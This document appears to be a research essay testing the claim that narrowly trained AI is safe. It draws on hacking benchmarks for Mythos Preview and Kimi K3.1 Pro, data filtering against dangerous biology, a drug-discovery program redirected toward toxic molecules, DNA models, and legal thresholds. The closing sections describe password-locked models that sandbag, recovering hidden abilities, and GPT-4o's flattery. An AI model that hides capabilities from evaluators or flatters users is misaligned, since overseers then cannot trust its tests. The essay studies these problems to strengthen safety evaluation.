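| Competition mathematics (USAMO 2026) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 55 times |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 3.7 times |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 2.4 times |
| Writing exploits for known flaws in varied software (ExploitGym) | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12 times |
| Writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | Under 1% | 72.4% | Over 250 times |

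The smallest gain was on one hacking test, CyberGym, and the gain on another, ExploitGym, was smaller than the gain in competition mathematics. The improvement therefore wasn't simply a jump in hacking. The odds give only a rough comparison, because CyberGym may have had little room left for improvement.

The Firefox result is the most dramatic, but almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. The test was therefore close to repeating one or two hard tasks 250 times, and scores on such a test can swing from nearly complete failure to frequent success. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models.

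Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of sudden jumps may apply here. An exploit takes many steps and a single mistake can ruin it, so a modest gain in reliability at each step could look like a sudden jump in hacking ability.

General ability also rose faster than before. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the previous trend on its own index of general capability. That trend was rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of seven months in hacking. The two indexes use different tests and trend lines, but five months is well within the interval around Epoch AI's estimate. This is perhaps the best public evidence for Anthropic's account.

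The critic Gary Marcus, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, took the other view, calling the model "tuned to particular things" and no better at biology than its predecessor. His description fits Millidge's argument that RL drove the improvement, since programs can check code and many mathematics answers more easily than most work in biology. But it doesn't show whether the RL included hacking. The system card attributes the general jump to "specific human research advances", which could mean better RL or something else.

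### Why programming is so close to hacking

Even if Anthropic's account is right, Mythos Preview would be weak evidence that skills transfer between distant subjects. Programmers looking for bugs and people looking for security flaws work in much the same way. They read code, work out what it will do with unexpected input, run it and try again. An exploit is also software, and many of the bugs that programmers routinely fix are security flaws.

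Models that score higher in software engineering also tend to score higher in hacking. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published results for seven earlier models. Their scores in software engineering and on CVE-Bench, a hacking test, have a correlation of about 0.88. The hacking scores ranged from 26.7% to 66.7%, while scores on a broad knowledge test ranged only from 85.5% to 90.2%. Seven models are a small sample, and companies that invest heavily in programming may also invest in security, so the correlation doesn't show that one skill produces the other.

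The training data for general and hacking ability also overlaps. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that language models work best on inputs resembling their training data, such as widely used open-source software. The flaws Anthropic chose to publicise were in that kind of software, including OpenBSD and the Linux kernel. Discussions of past flaws and their fixes are also common on the internet, so the model's training data probably included a great deal about security before any RL began.

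Programming and hacking are such similar skills that developers have little reason to expect a model trained only for programming to be unable to hack, even if that training sounds narrow and harmless. Experiments on transfer between mathematics and code are better evidence on whether training in mathematics alone would produce a model that can hack.

### What outsiders would need to see

Records of Mythos Preview's RL training would do much to settle the dispute about the model. Outsiders would need to know how many training tasks rewarded it for finding or exploiting a flaw, what share of all RL those tasks made up, and whether the programming tasks included security work that wasn't labelled as such. The contents page of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model lists sections on evaluating training environments and monitoring training data. Anthropic did this to look for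 sources of misalignment, but a similar review could count security tasks.

Hacking scores from different points in training would also help. They would favor Anthropic's account if ability rose mostly during general programming practice, and Millidge's if it jumped when training began to include security tasks.

The most convincing evidence would come from training a second copy of the model without any security tasks or data and comparing the hacking ability of the two. Retraining a model this large from scratch would be very expensive, but a developer could repeat only the later stages or use a smaller model.

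### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison like this in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on later training, including RL across hundreds of domains. According to Maier's summary of the announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model's hacking ability rose steadily with this extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security tasks in the RL mix and to security material in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

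Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed this data from both stages. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company kept general coding skills. It then tested whether the model could write working exploits for real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

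| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, trained without it | 81.0% |

The extra training raised the score by 57.2 points, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This may understate the effect, because scores near 100% have little room to rise. In log-odds, the removal reduced the gain by about 27%, so most of the improvement remained on either measure.

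This is better evidence for a by-product than anything public about Mythos Preview, but there are other possible explanations. The filters may have missed some security material. Kimi K3 could already write exploits for a third of the tasks, and filtering the data for later training stages couldn't remove what it had learned earlier. The additional programming training may have brought out that knowledge instead of building hacking ability from nothing.

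The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. If so, some of Kimi K3's ability could have come from Fable. But in Li and colleagues' distillation experiments, skills spread broadly mainly between models with the same base.

Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, even though its original RL mix contained security tasks. Anthropic's statement has the same ambiguity. Moonshot's experience shows that a developer can reward a model for hacking during general training without setting out to build a hacking model, and may notice only when it investigates a rising score.

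The removal kept Kimi K3.1 Pro from scoring highest among open models on this test, where DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. But the released version still solved most of the tasks, so the removal didn't make the model safe in absolute terms.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining

Researchers have had more success with dangerous biology, where they intervened much earlier in training. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which the team had tried to remove material that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then checked them more closely. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

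The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology, once the researchers had excluded questions that a model could answer from clues in the wording. They did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, far better than models given safeguards after pretraining.

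But the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might, so filtering had removed facts without removing the ability to read and reason about them.

Other filtering experiments have had mixed results. Anthropic reported in 2025 that filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

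Neil Rathi and Alec Radford followed up in 2026 with "Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering", which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents did less damage to other abilities for the same loss of medical ability. Filtering also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computation. That model was still small by commercial standards, so it's uncertain whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

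### Abilities that need facts and abilities that need reasoning

One explanation for the difference between hacking and biology is that hacking relies mainly on reasoning, while biology relies on specific facts. A model can't work out a particular pathogen's properties from general principles if it has never read about them. But it may still find a software flaw it has never read about, because the code contains most of the necessary information and the model has learned to read code from general programming practice.

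Filtered models could use biological information in a prompt, which fits this explanation. So does the Qwen3 experiment, in which RL on mathematics improved programming much more than scores on healthcare exams. But the two main removal experiments differ in too many ways to establish the contrast by themselves.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | "Deep Ignorance" |
|---|---|---|
| Stage at which developers removed data | Mid-training and RL, on top of an existing model | Pretraining, from scratch |
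| Size of model | About 3 trillion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Test | Write exploits with the source code available | Answer questions from memory |
| Result | Most of the ability remained | Scores close to chance |

Moonshot might have achieved much more by filtering from the start of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues might have found a smaller effect if they had tested whether a large model could plan laboratory work when given the relevant papers. Hacking and making biological weapons also both require facts and reasoning. A hacker has to know the quirks of particular systems, and someone making a biological weapon has to plan and troubleshoot.

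For a fairer comparison, researchers would pretrain models of the same size from scratch, removing security material from one model's training data and dangerous biology from another's. They would then give each model two tests in the subject removed, one on facts it had to remember and one on unfamiliar problems with all the necessary information supplied. If the contrast is real, filtering should lower scores much more on the memory test than on the problem-solving test in both subjects. If the model without security material did well on both tests and the model without dangerous biology did badly on both, the cause would be something else about the subjects, such as how much related material the filters had left behind.

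## Specialised systems that can do harm, and the rules that exempt them

Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro are general models, so their hacking ability is little help in testing step 4, the claim that only general systems are dangerous. Testing that claim requires a system that does one kind of job and could cause serious harm by doing it. The best examples come from chemistry and biology.

### A drug-discovery program with its scoring reversed

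Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in North Carolina, uses a program called MegaSyn to look for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them, normally marking them down for predicted toxicity. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked the company to speak about how someone might misuse such software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had the program favour toxic molecules instead and ran it overnight on a 2015 Mac.

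The software generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, so they did not narrow down the list or make any of the molecules. They published an account in 2022 with two co-authors, one of whom works at King's College London. The college's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to find drugs.

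After the change, MegaSyn still only proposed and scored molecules, so it gained no general ability. But a program that steers away from toxic molecules has to predict which ones are toxic, and the same predictions can steer it towards them. Many scientific tools probably share this problem, because preventing a harm often takes the same knowledge as causing it.

The new molecules may not be as toxic as the software predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, points out that Urbina and colleagues showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but did not establish how toxic any particular molecule is. The predictions are presumably least reliable for molecules unlike any that chemists have tested.

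### From a proposed molecule to a weapon

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022) objected, in the subtitle of a reply in *A different shade of grey*, that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. If a would-be attacker can look up a known agent, a list of new ones may add little. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

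An invented example shows when each of them would be right. Suppose a project has four stages, starting with design, and fails if any stage fails. The table shows how much a tool helps if it raises the chance of getting the design right to 90% but doesn't affect the other stages.

| Who is attempting the project | Chance at design stage without the tool | Chance at each other stage | Overall chance without the tool | Overall chance with the tool |
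|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Expert with no known design | 10% | 70% | 3% | 31% |
| Expert who can copy a known design | 90% | 70% | 31% | 31% |

The tool makes both the amateur and the first expert nine times as likely to succeed, but only the expert becomes a serious threat. It does not help an expert who already has a good design. Step 4 is therefore wrong about specialised tools when the tool removes a real obstacle and its user can do everything else. Step 4 is closer to right about amateurs, who would need help with every stage.

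Urbina and colleagues' result clearly shows that a narrow program can have a dangerous capability. It is much weaker evidence that this program made an attack more likely, because designing chemical weapons may not have been much of an obstacle.

### Models of DNA and proteins

To make Evo 2, the model that predicts DNA sequences, less dangerous, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect such viruses. But anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, so Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well the exclusion held.

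It held only partly. After a little extra training on some of the missing viruses, Evo 2 could model the genomes of their close relatives about as well as it modelled harmless DNA from its original training. The benefit was much smaller for more distant relatives, with no significant improvement in one experiment. Language models trained on mathematics also improved mostly in related skills.

Extra training also brought Evo 2's predictions about mutations close to those of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Using a simple probe, Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 already contained some of the relevant information. But its predictions still agreed only weakly with laboratory measurements, and modelling a genome well falls far short of designing a virus that works.

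"Deep Ignorance" filtered text about dangerous biology out of language models' training data, and the effect withstood retraining for much longer. This is possibly because related genomes are so similar that a few can stand in for many, whereas a model has to learn many facts in text separately. The two experiments also measured different abilities, so the comparison is loose.

Broader assessments of biological AI have become more concerned about what the tools can do. In March 2025 the US National Academies reported that AI tools could help to design fairly simple biological molecules but that none could design a new virus from scratch. That September, a team at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that it had used Evo models to write genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that some of the genomes worked in the laboratory. The team had started from a known virus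 and most of the designs it tested failed, so the result didn't contradict the National Academies' finding. But according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a 2026 paper, the result raised concerns that similar methods could work for small viruses with pandemic potential.

A more general concern in the 2026 paper is that predictions from biological models replace some of the slow trial and error in the laboratory. This would be most useful to people who already know how to run a laboratory, like the experts in the invented example.

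RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological AI tools in 2025 and placed 13 of them in the category needing the most urgent action. Eight of the 13 were fully open. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should concentrate on capabilities that could contribute to a large outbreak and test for them before a model is released. This approach applies to both specialised and general models because it starts from the possible harm.

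Someone could defend step 4 by calling Evo 2 a general model, as Bengio and colleagues do. But "general" would then include a system that can't write a sentence, and step 4 would no longer support the conclusion that a model trained only on biology is safe.

### Which harms need general ability

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* says that loss of control depends on AGI but that several kinds of misuse don't. Its examples of misuse are biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and help with building a dirty bomb.

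The difference arises mainly because a person who misuses a tool supplies the goal, chooses the target and deals with surprises. A system that escaped human control would have to do all of this itself while people tried to stop it. A DNA model has learned nothing about computer networks, money or people, so by Richens and colleagues' reasoning it could not do this.

Some of Transformer's examples are weaker evidence against step 4. One is the excessive flattery of GPT-4o, which is a general model. Another is helping a beginner to build a dirty bomb, which would involve explaining many subjects and answering unexpected questions. The article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". Such a system could have had very broad training, because uneven abilities don't have to come from a narrow objective.

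In a 2021 essay on the risks of narrow AI, Ngo suggested why narrow training might be enough for some harmful tasks, such as emotional manipulation. Developers could collect a lot of feedback on manipulation because there are so many people to learn from. Manipulating one person depends little on the rest of the world, and human psychology changes slowly, so the data stays useful. Ngo imagined weak versions of such a system spreading propaganda to millions of voters, and stronger ones targeting individual politicians.

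The same conditions hold for much of chemistry, where a molecule's properties don't depend on politics and old measurements stay valid. They don't hold for a long campaign of extortion. Ngo asked how anyone could train a system on whether a certain kind of extortion leads to an arrest months later. A system that planned around police and public opposition would need reasoning roughly as general as a person's.

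Ngo made the point about extortion while criticising a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which society gradually loses control to systems that pursue easily measured goals. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant narrow systems, and Ngo no longer fully supported that part of the essay. The exchange doesn't change the distinction between the two kinds of task. Both writers were discussing systems that understood the world in detail when they wrote about loss of control.

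Hacking is harder to classify. A specialised program might find flaws in one kind of software without any wider ability, but breaking into a whole company takes a long series of varied steps. The best-documented AI hackers are general models, so they don't show what a narrow one could do.

### How the law defines a general model

Lawmakers often have to decide which models to regulate before anyone knows what they can do. Several have used generality as the criterion.

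The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give a first test for this, which a model passes if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land reports that the Commission's experts based the 10²³ figure on eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters.

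The speech-transcription and weather models that fall outside the definition can be well above this threshold. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a guide by the law firm Weil, describes the guidelines' examples, each of which took 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the threshold. The weather model would fail the first test anyway, because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

Neither exemption looks dangerous. The European Commission regulates general-purpose models partly because other companies build many products on them and need to know the models' limits, and few companies would build on a weather model in this way. But the Act's strictest duties also apply only to general-purpose models, specifically those with "systemic risk", whose developers have to assess serious risks, run adversarial tests and report incidents. A developer could train a hazardous single-purpose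 model without having any of these duties, though laws against chemical and biological weapons would still apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission judges each case separately, so it might decide that a broad biological model has significant generality.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies on a different definition. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a foundation model must meet three conditions:

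- its developer trained it on a broad data set
- its developer designed it for generality of output
- people can adapt it to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

California's main duties cover developers of "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Part of its definition depends on what the developer intended, whereas the EU's definition depends on what the model can do. A model that was designed for one task but turned out to be general could therefore be easier to exempt in California than in the EU.

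The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making a chemical or biological weapon, if that help could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. The definition covers such help only if it comes from a frontier model. The legislature acknowledged that smaller foundation models might also become dangerous. From 2027, state officials must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions every year. The definition of "foundation model" is not among them, so the annual review would not necessarily consider specialised systems.

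An American executive order of October 2023 came closest to treating a specialised field separately. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes the exception, which set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2.

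Evo 2 shows how much these rules differ. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the product of these two numbers, or about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Rule | Type of model | Threshold (operations) | Would it cover Evo 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Significant generality, usually with language, image or video output | 10²³ | Probably not, because it generates DNA |
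| EU, systemic risk | General-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities | 10²⁵ | Probably not |
| California, SB 53 | Foundation models | 10²⁶ | No |
| US order of 2023, main threshold | Any | 10²⁶ | No |
| US order of 2023, biological threshold | Trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Yes, had it stayed in force |

Even the biological threshold had gaps. MegaSyn designs small molecules rather than biological sequences, and it needs little computation. At a trillion operations a second, which is generous for a 2015 Mac, its six-hour overnight run comes to about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. That excludes the model's original training, but to reach 10²³ operations, the training would have had to take millions of times as much computation as the overnight run. A threshold low enough to cover such a program would also cover a great deal of ordinary scientific software, so regulators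 would have to test for particular abilities instead.

### Plans that rely on narrow AI

Some researchers want to go further than exempting narrow systems and make them the main way people use AI. Their chief concern is loss of control.

In "Reframing Superintelligence" (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler expected companies to automate one task after another, including developing new AI. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Together the services could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

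Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, takes a stricter view in "Keep the Future Human" (2025). He sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the computation used to train and run AI, and tighten the rules as a system combines more of the three properties. In the meantime, people would build "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre doesn't assume all such tools are safe, and would still regulate them according to their risk.

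Draft treaties make similar exceptions. PauseAI, a campaign group, says its proposal would stop only the largest general-purpose systems and leave almost all existing AI legal. A 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by Peter Barnett and others, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would let an international body allow exceptions in fields such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

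By the estimate above, Evo 2 would exceed the draft's limit and need an exception, while MegaSyn would need no permission. This is consistent with the draft's purpose of preventing superintelligence, since a molecule generator is not a step towards it. But a government that adopted the treaty would still need separate rules for chemical and biological misuse.

Narrow systems with short, well-defined tasks are easier to check. Relying on them for as long as possible would give researchers more time to learn how to control general systems, even if it didn't work forever. However, Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that systems able to act for themselves will outperform tools, because they can also choose which information to gather and which calculations to run. A company that offered only tools might therefore lose customers to one that didn't.

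### Combining narrow systems

People can also combine narrow systems to do what none of them could do alone. In the invented example, one tool barely helped the amateur. If the amateur had a separate tool for each of the four stages, and each raised the chance of success at its stage to 90%, the overall chance would rise from 0.01% to about 66%, even though no single tool would look especially dangerous.

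The calculation leaves out coordination. Someone has to divide the project into stages, pass results from one tool to the next and notice when something goes wrong. An amateur may be bad at this, but a general model might do it for them. In "Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools" (2024), Andres Bran and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to 18 specialised tools. The combined system planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and had a robotic laboratory make it. GPT-4 supplied the coordination, so the experiment doesn't show that narrow systems can combine without a general component.

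Drexler accepts that the combination would be general. In his proposal, safety comes from how people organise the services. People would set the tasks, each service would stop when its job was done, and independent services could check each other's work. He argues that designers can prevent the services from colluding, for example by training them differently and giving them no memory of earlier tasks. Aguirre's rules would presumably apply to the combination as well as its parts, so a set of tools that became autonomous, general and highly capable would face the same restrictions as a single model with those properties.

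These replies are reasonable for loss of control, although they depend on people continuing to organise the services in this way. They do much less to prevent misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm will set harmful tasks, and services that reliably follow instructions will carry them out. Drexler recognised that his model left this danger in place.

Existing rules also only partly cover harm from combined systems. California's law excludes harm from a frontier model working with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. If a small general model coordinated a dangerous design tool, no frontier model would be involved, so the law's main duties wouldn't apply.

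Urbina and colleagues suggested controlling access instead. Companies could run a drug-discovery program on their own servers, check users' credentials before giving them access and limit how many molecules each person could generate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology makes weapons much easier to develop. These controls would work equally well for narrow and general systems, but companies can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and most of the biological tools that RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated as most urgent were fully open.

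## How to write the judgement down and test it

People who exempt a system because its training was narrow are predicting what it can't do. They rarely write the prediction down in a form others can check, although researchers have built several tools that would help.

### Tools that already exist

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers writing AI safety papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Eight of its fifteen questions are about how the work might make advanced AI safer, six are about the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the last is for anything else. One question is whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including prediction, reasoning, planning and data compression. Another is whether general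 cognitive ability is known to strongly predict people's skill at the task.

Neither the question about general goals nor the one about human aptitude separates GPT-2 from AlphaZero. Predicting text is a form of compression and playing Go takes planning, so researchers would have to tick the box about general goals for both systems. The question about human aptitude is open to Chollet's objection that a skill can show general ability in a person but not in a program.

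Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who improve a safety metric to also measure the method's effect on "correlates of general capabilities", such as reward in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labelled photos. They call any general improvement a "capabilities externality". A developer who has trained a model on one task can use the same measurement to find out what else has changed, though Atari and ImageNet would be poor choices for a language model.

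Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, show how to build a better measure from many benchmarks. They collected scores for 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, and rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of tests along which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

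Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models.

The team then checked how closely other tests' rankings of the chat models matched their ranking by general capability. Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking rose with general capability, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.88. Intuition was a poor guide to which tests would show this pattern. For example, two common measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.20 and 0.96 with accuracy.

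All these models had learned from broad text, so the correlations don't show that training on mathematics alone would increase hazardous knowledge. Filtering training data can also separate general capability from hazardous knowledge, as it did in "Deep Ignorance". To study one training run, an evaluator could calculate the same model's capability score before and after the run. This avoids dividing by a low starting score, which distorted the Transferability Index. But an average over twelve tests would barely change if the model gained a single dangerous skill, so the evaluator has to test for that skill separately.

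### Arguing that a model is unable to do harm

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The simplest version for AI is the *inability argument*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

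*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to write down and test a judgement about a model's hacking abilities. The developer starts with a specific danger, such as a model helping a technical person with no hacking expertise to find flaws in critical infrastructure. It then picks exercises that stand in for the real task and measures how well people at different skill levels do on them. If the model can't raise the non-expert's performance to the next skill level, and the evaluators fully elicited its abilities, the developer may claim that the model is unable to pose that danger. The template also has a place for "defeaters", written reasons why the argument might fail. For instance, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose exercises that the model does badly on, or a hostile government might have better training data than the evaluators.

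*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends establishing a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task. It also predicts that inability arguments will stop working for very capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues, with full safety cases as the eventual aim. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, adds that someone from another team must write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must answer it. A developer who claims that a model is safe because its training was narrow could ask for the same kind of dissent.

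Inability arguments depend mostly on tests the model has failed, whereas the inference from narrow training depends on how developers built the model. The two can support each other, because testers can try only a small sample of tasks and a model's training history may explain why it would fail at the rest. That explanation is convincing only if someone tests it too.

### A prediction for each step

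The table turns the five steps into predictions about a model trained on some task X. The developer would write these predictions down before training starts. The five-point margin is only an example, and a developer might choose a smaller one for a more dangerous skill.

| Step | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The objective is narrow | Training records show a score for X and nothing else, at every stage and for any teacher model | A stage, reward or teacher that covers other tasks |
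| 2. Training builds only what the objective rewards | The model gains only the abilities on a list that the developer wrote in advance | A gain in an ability missing from the list |
| 3. What training builds does not transfer | On tasks outside X, the trained copy beats the starting model by less than five points | A gain whose 95% interval lies entirely above five points |
| 4. Only general systems are dangerous | Specialists do no better at a harmless stand-in for the feared task when they have the model | A clear improvement with the model |
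| 5. Tests would show general ability before it did harm | Testers find an ability that a colleague has hidden in a copy of the model | An ability that testers miss, or one that surfaces only after release |

A developer could easily cheat on the prediction for step 2 by writing a list so long that nothing would refute it. If the list for a mathematics model includes "reasoning about how computer systems work", the prediction may hold, but it no longer gives any reassurance about hacking. OpenAI's hide-and-seek researchers would have had the opposite problem. Their list would have been too short, because nobody would have thought to include box surfing.

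For step 5, researchers can already hide an ability through "password locking", which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes as training a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a trigger string. The testers don't know the string and have to recover the ability by other means. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering abilities from eleven locked models by editing their internal activity, with results as good as fine-tuning. A team that can't recover an ability its own colleagues hid should not put much trust in its other failed tests. Success is weaker evidence about the team's methods, since an ability that a model hides without being trained to may be harder to recover.

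### Running the tests

Pretraining makes it hard to tell what narrow training added, so step 3 needs a comparison between four models. Let A be a pretrained model and B the same model after training on X. Let C be a model without the broad pretraining and D that model after training on X. On any test outside X,

dependence on pretraining = (B − A) − (D − C)

If B beats A by 15 points and D does no better than C, the narrow training had an effect only because the model already knew a great deal. That result would be a reason to distrust the claim that a model was "trained only for X" whenever X was just the last stage of its training. If the narrow training is RL on a language model, developers would have to pretrain C on text about X alone, because an untrained network would almost never earn a reward.

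The tests should range from tasks similar to the training to tasks very different from it. For a model trained on formal proofs, the most similar might be unseen proofs in the same field of mathematics, followed by proofs that a short program is correct, ordinary programming, finding flaws in unfamiliar code, and recalling facts about chemistry. People who don't know the results should rank the tasks by similarity to the training, because someone who knew them might decide that any task with a large gain was similar. Some tasks should supply all the necessary facts, and others should require the model to recall them.

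Next, testers give A and B the same brief fine-tuning on each kind of task, to separate new abilities from latent ones. *Safety Cases* suggests having specialists do the tasks and using their work as the training examples. Fine-tuning can miss an ability when there are too few examples, or when the model would succeed with a different strategy from the specialists'. RL is a less reliable check because a model that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from.

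The developer repeats the comparison with models of several sizes, since the Absolute Zero results were opposite at two sizes. Testers should record partial credit as well as complete successes.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a model fails every trial of a dangerous task. If the trials are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

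p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*R-BED* (2026) uses this formula and reports that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials are enough to put the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively. The rule of three is a shortcut that puts the limit at roughly 3/n after n clean trials. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the rule to its use in emergency medicine. The last column below shows what someone could achieve with 20 attempts if the true rate were equal to the limit.

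| Trials, all failures | 95% upper limit on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% | 87% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% |

Fifty failures therefore rule out very little if an attacker can keep trying. The limit also applies only to tasks like those in the test, at the level of elicitation the testers used. Making 300 attempts at a single puzzle does not give 300 independent trials of puzzle-solving.

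For tasks with several stages, how reassuring a record of no successes is depends on how much progress the model loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a task with four stages, each of which a model has failed ten times from a prepared starting point. They ask how many attempts the model could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. An intruder who already has a foothold in a network is often closer to the second case.

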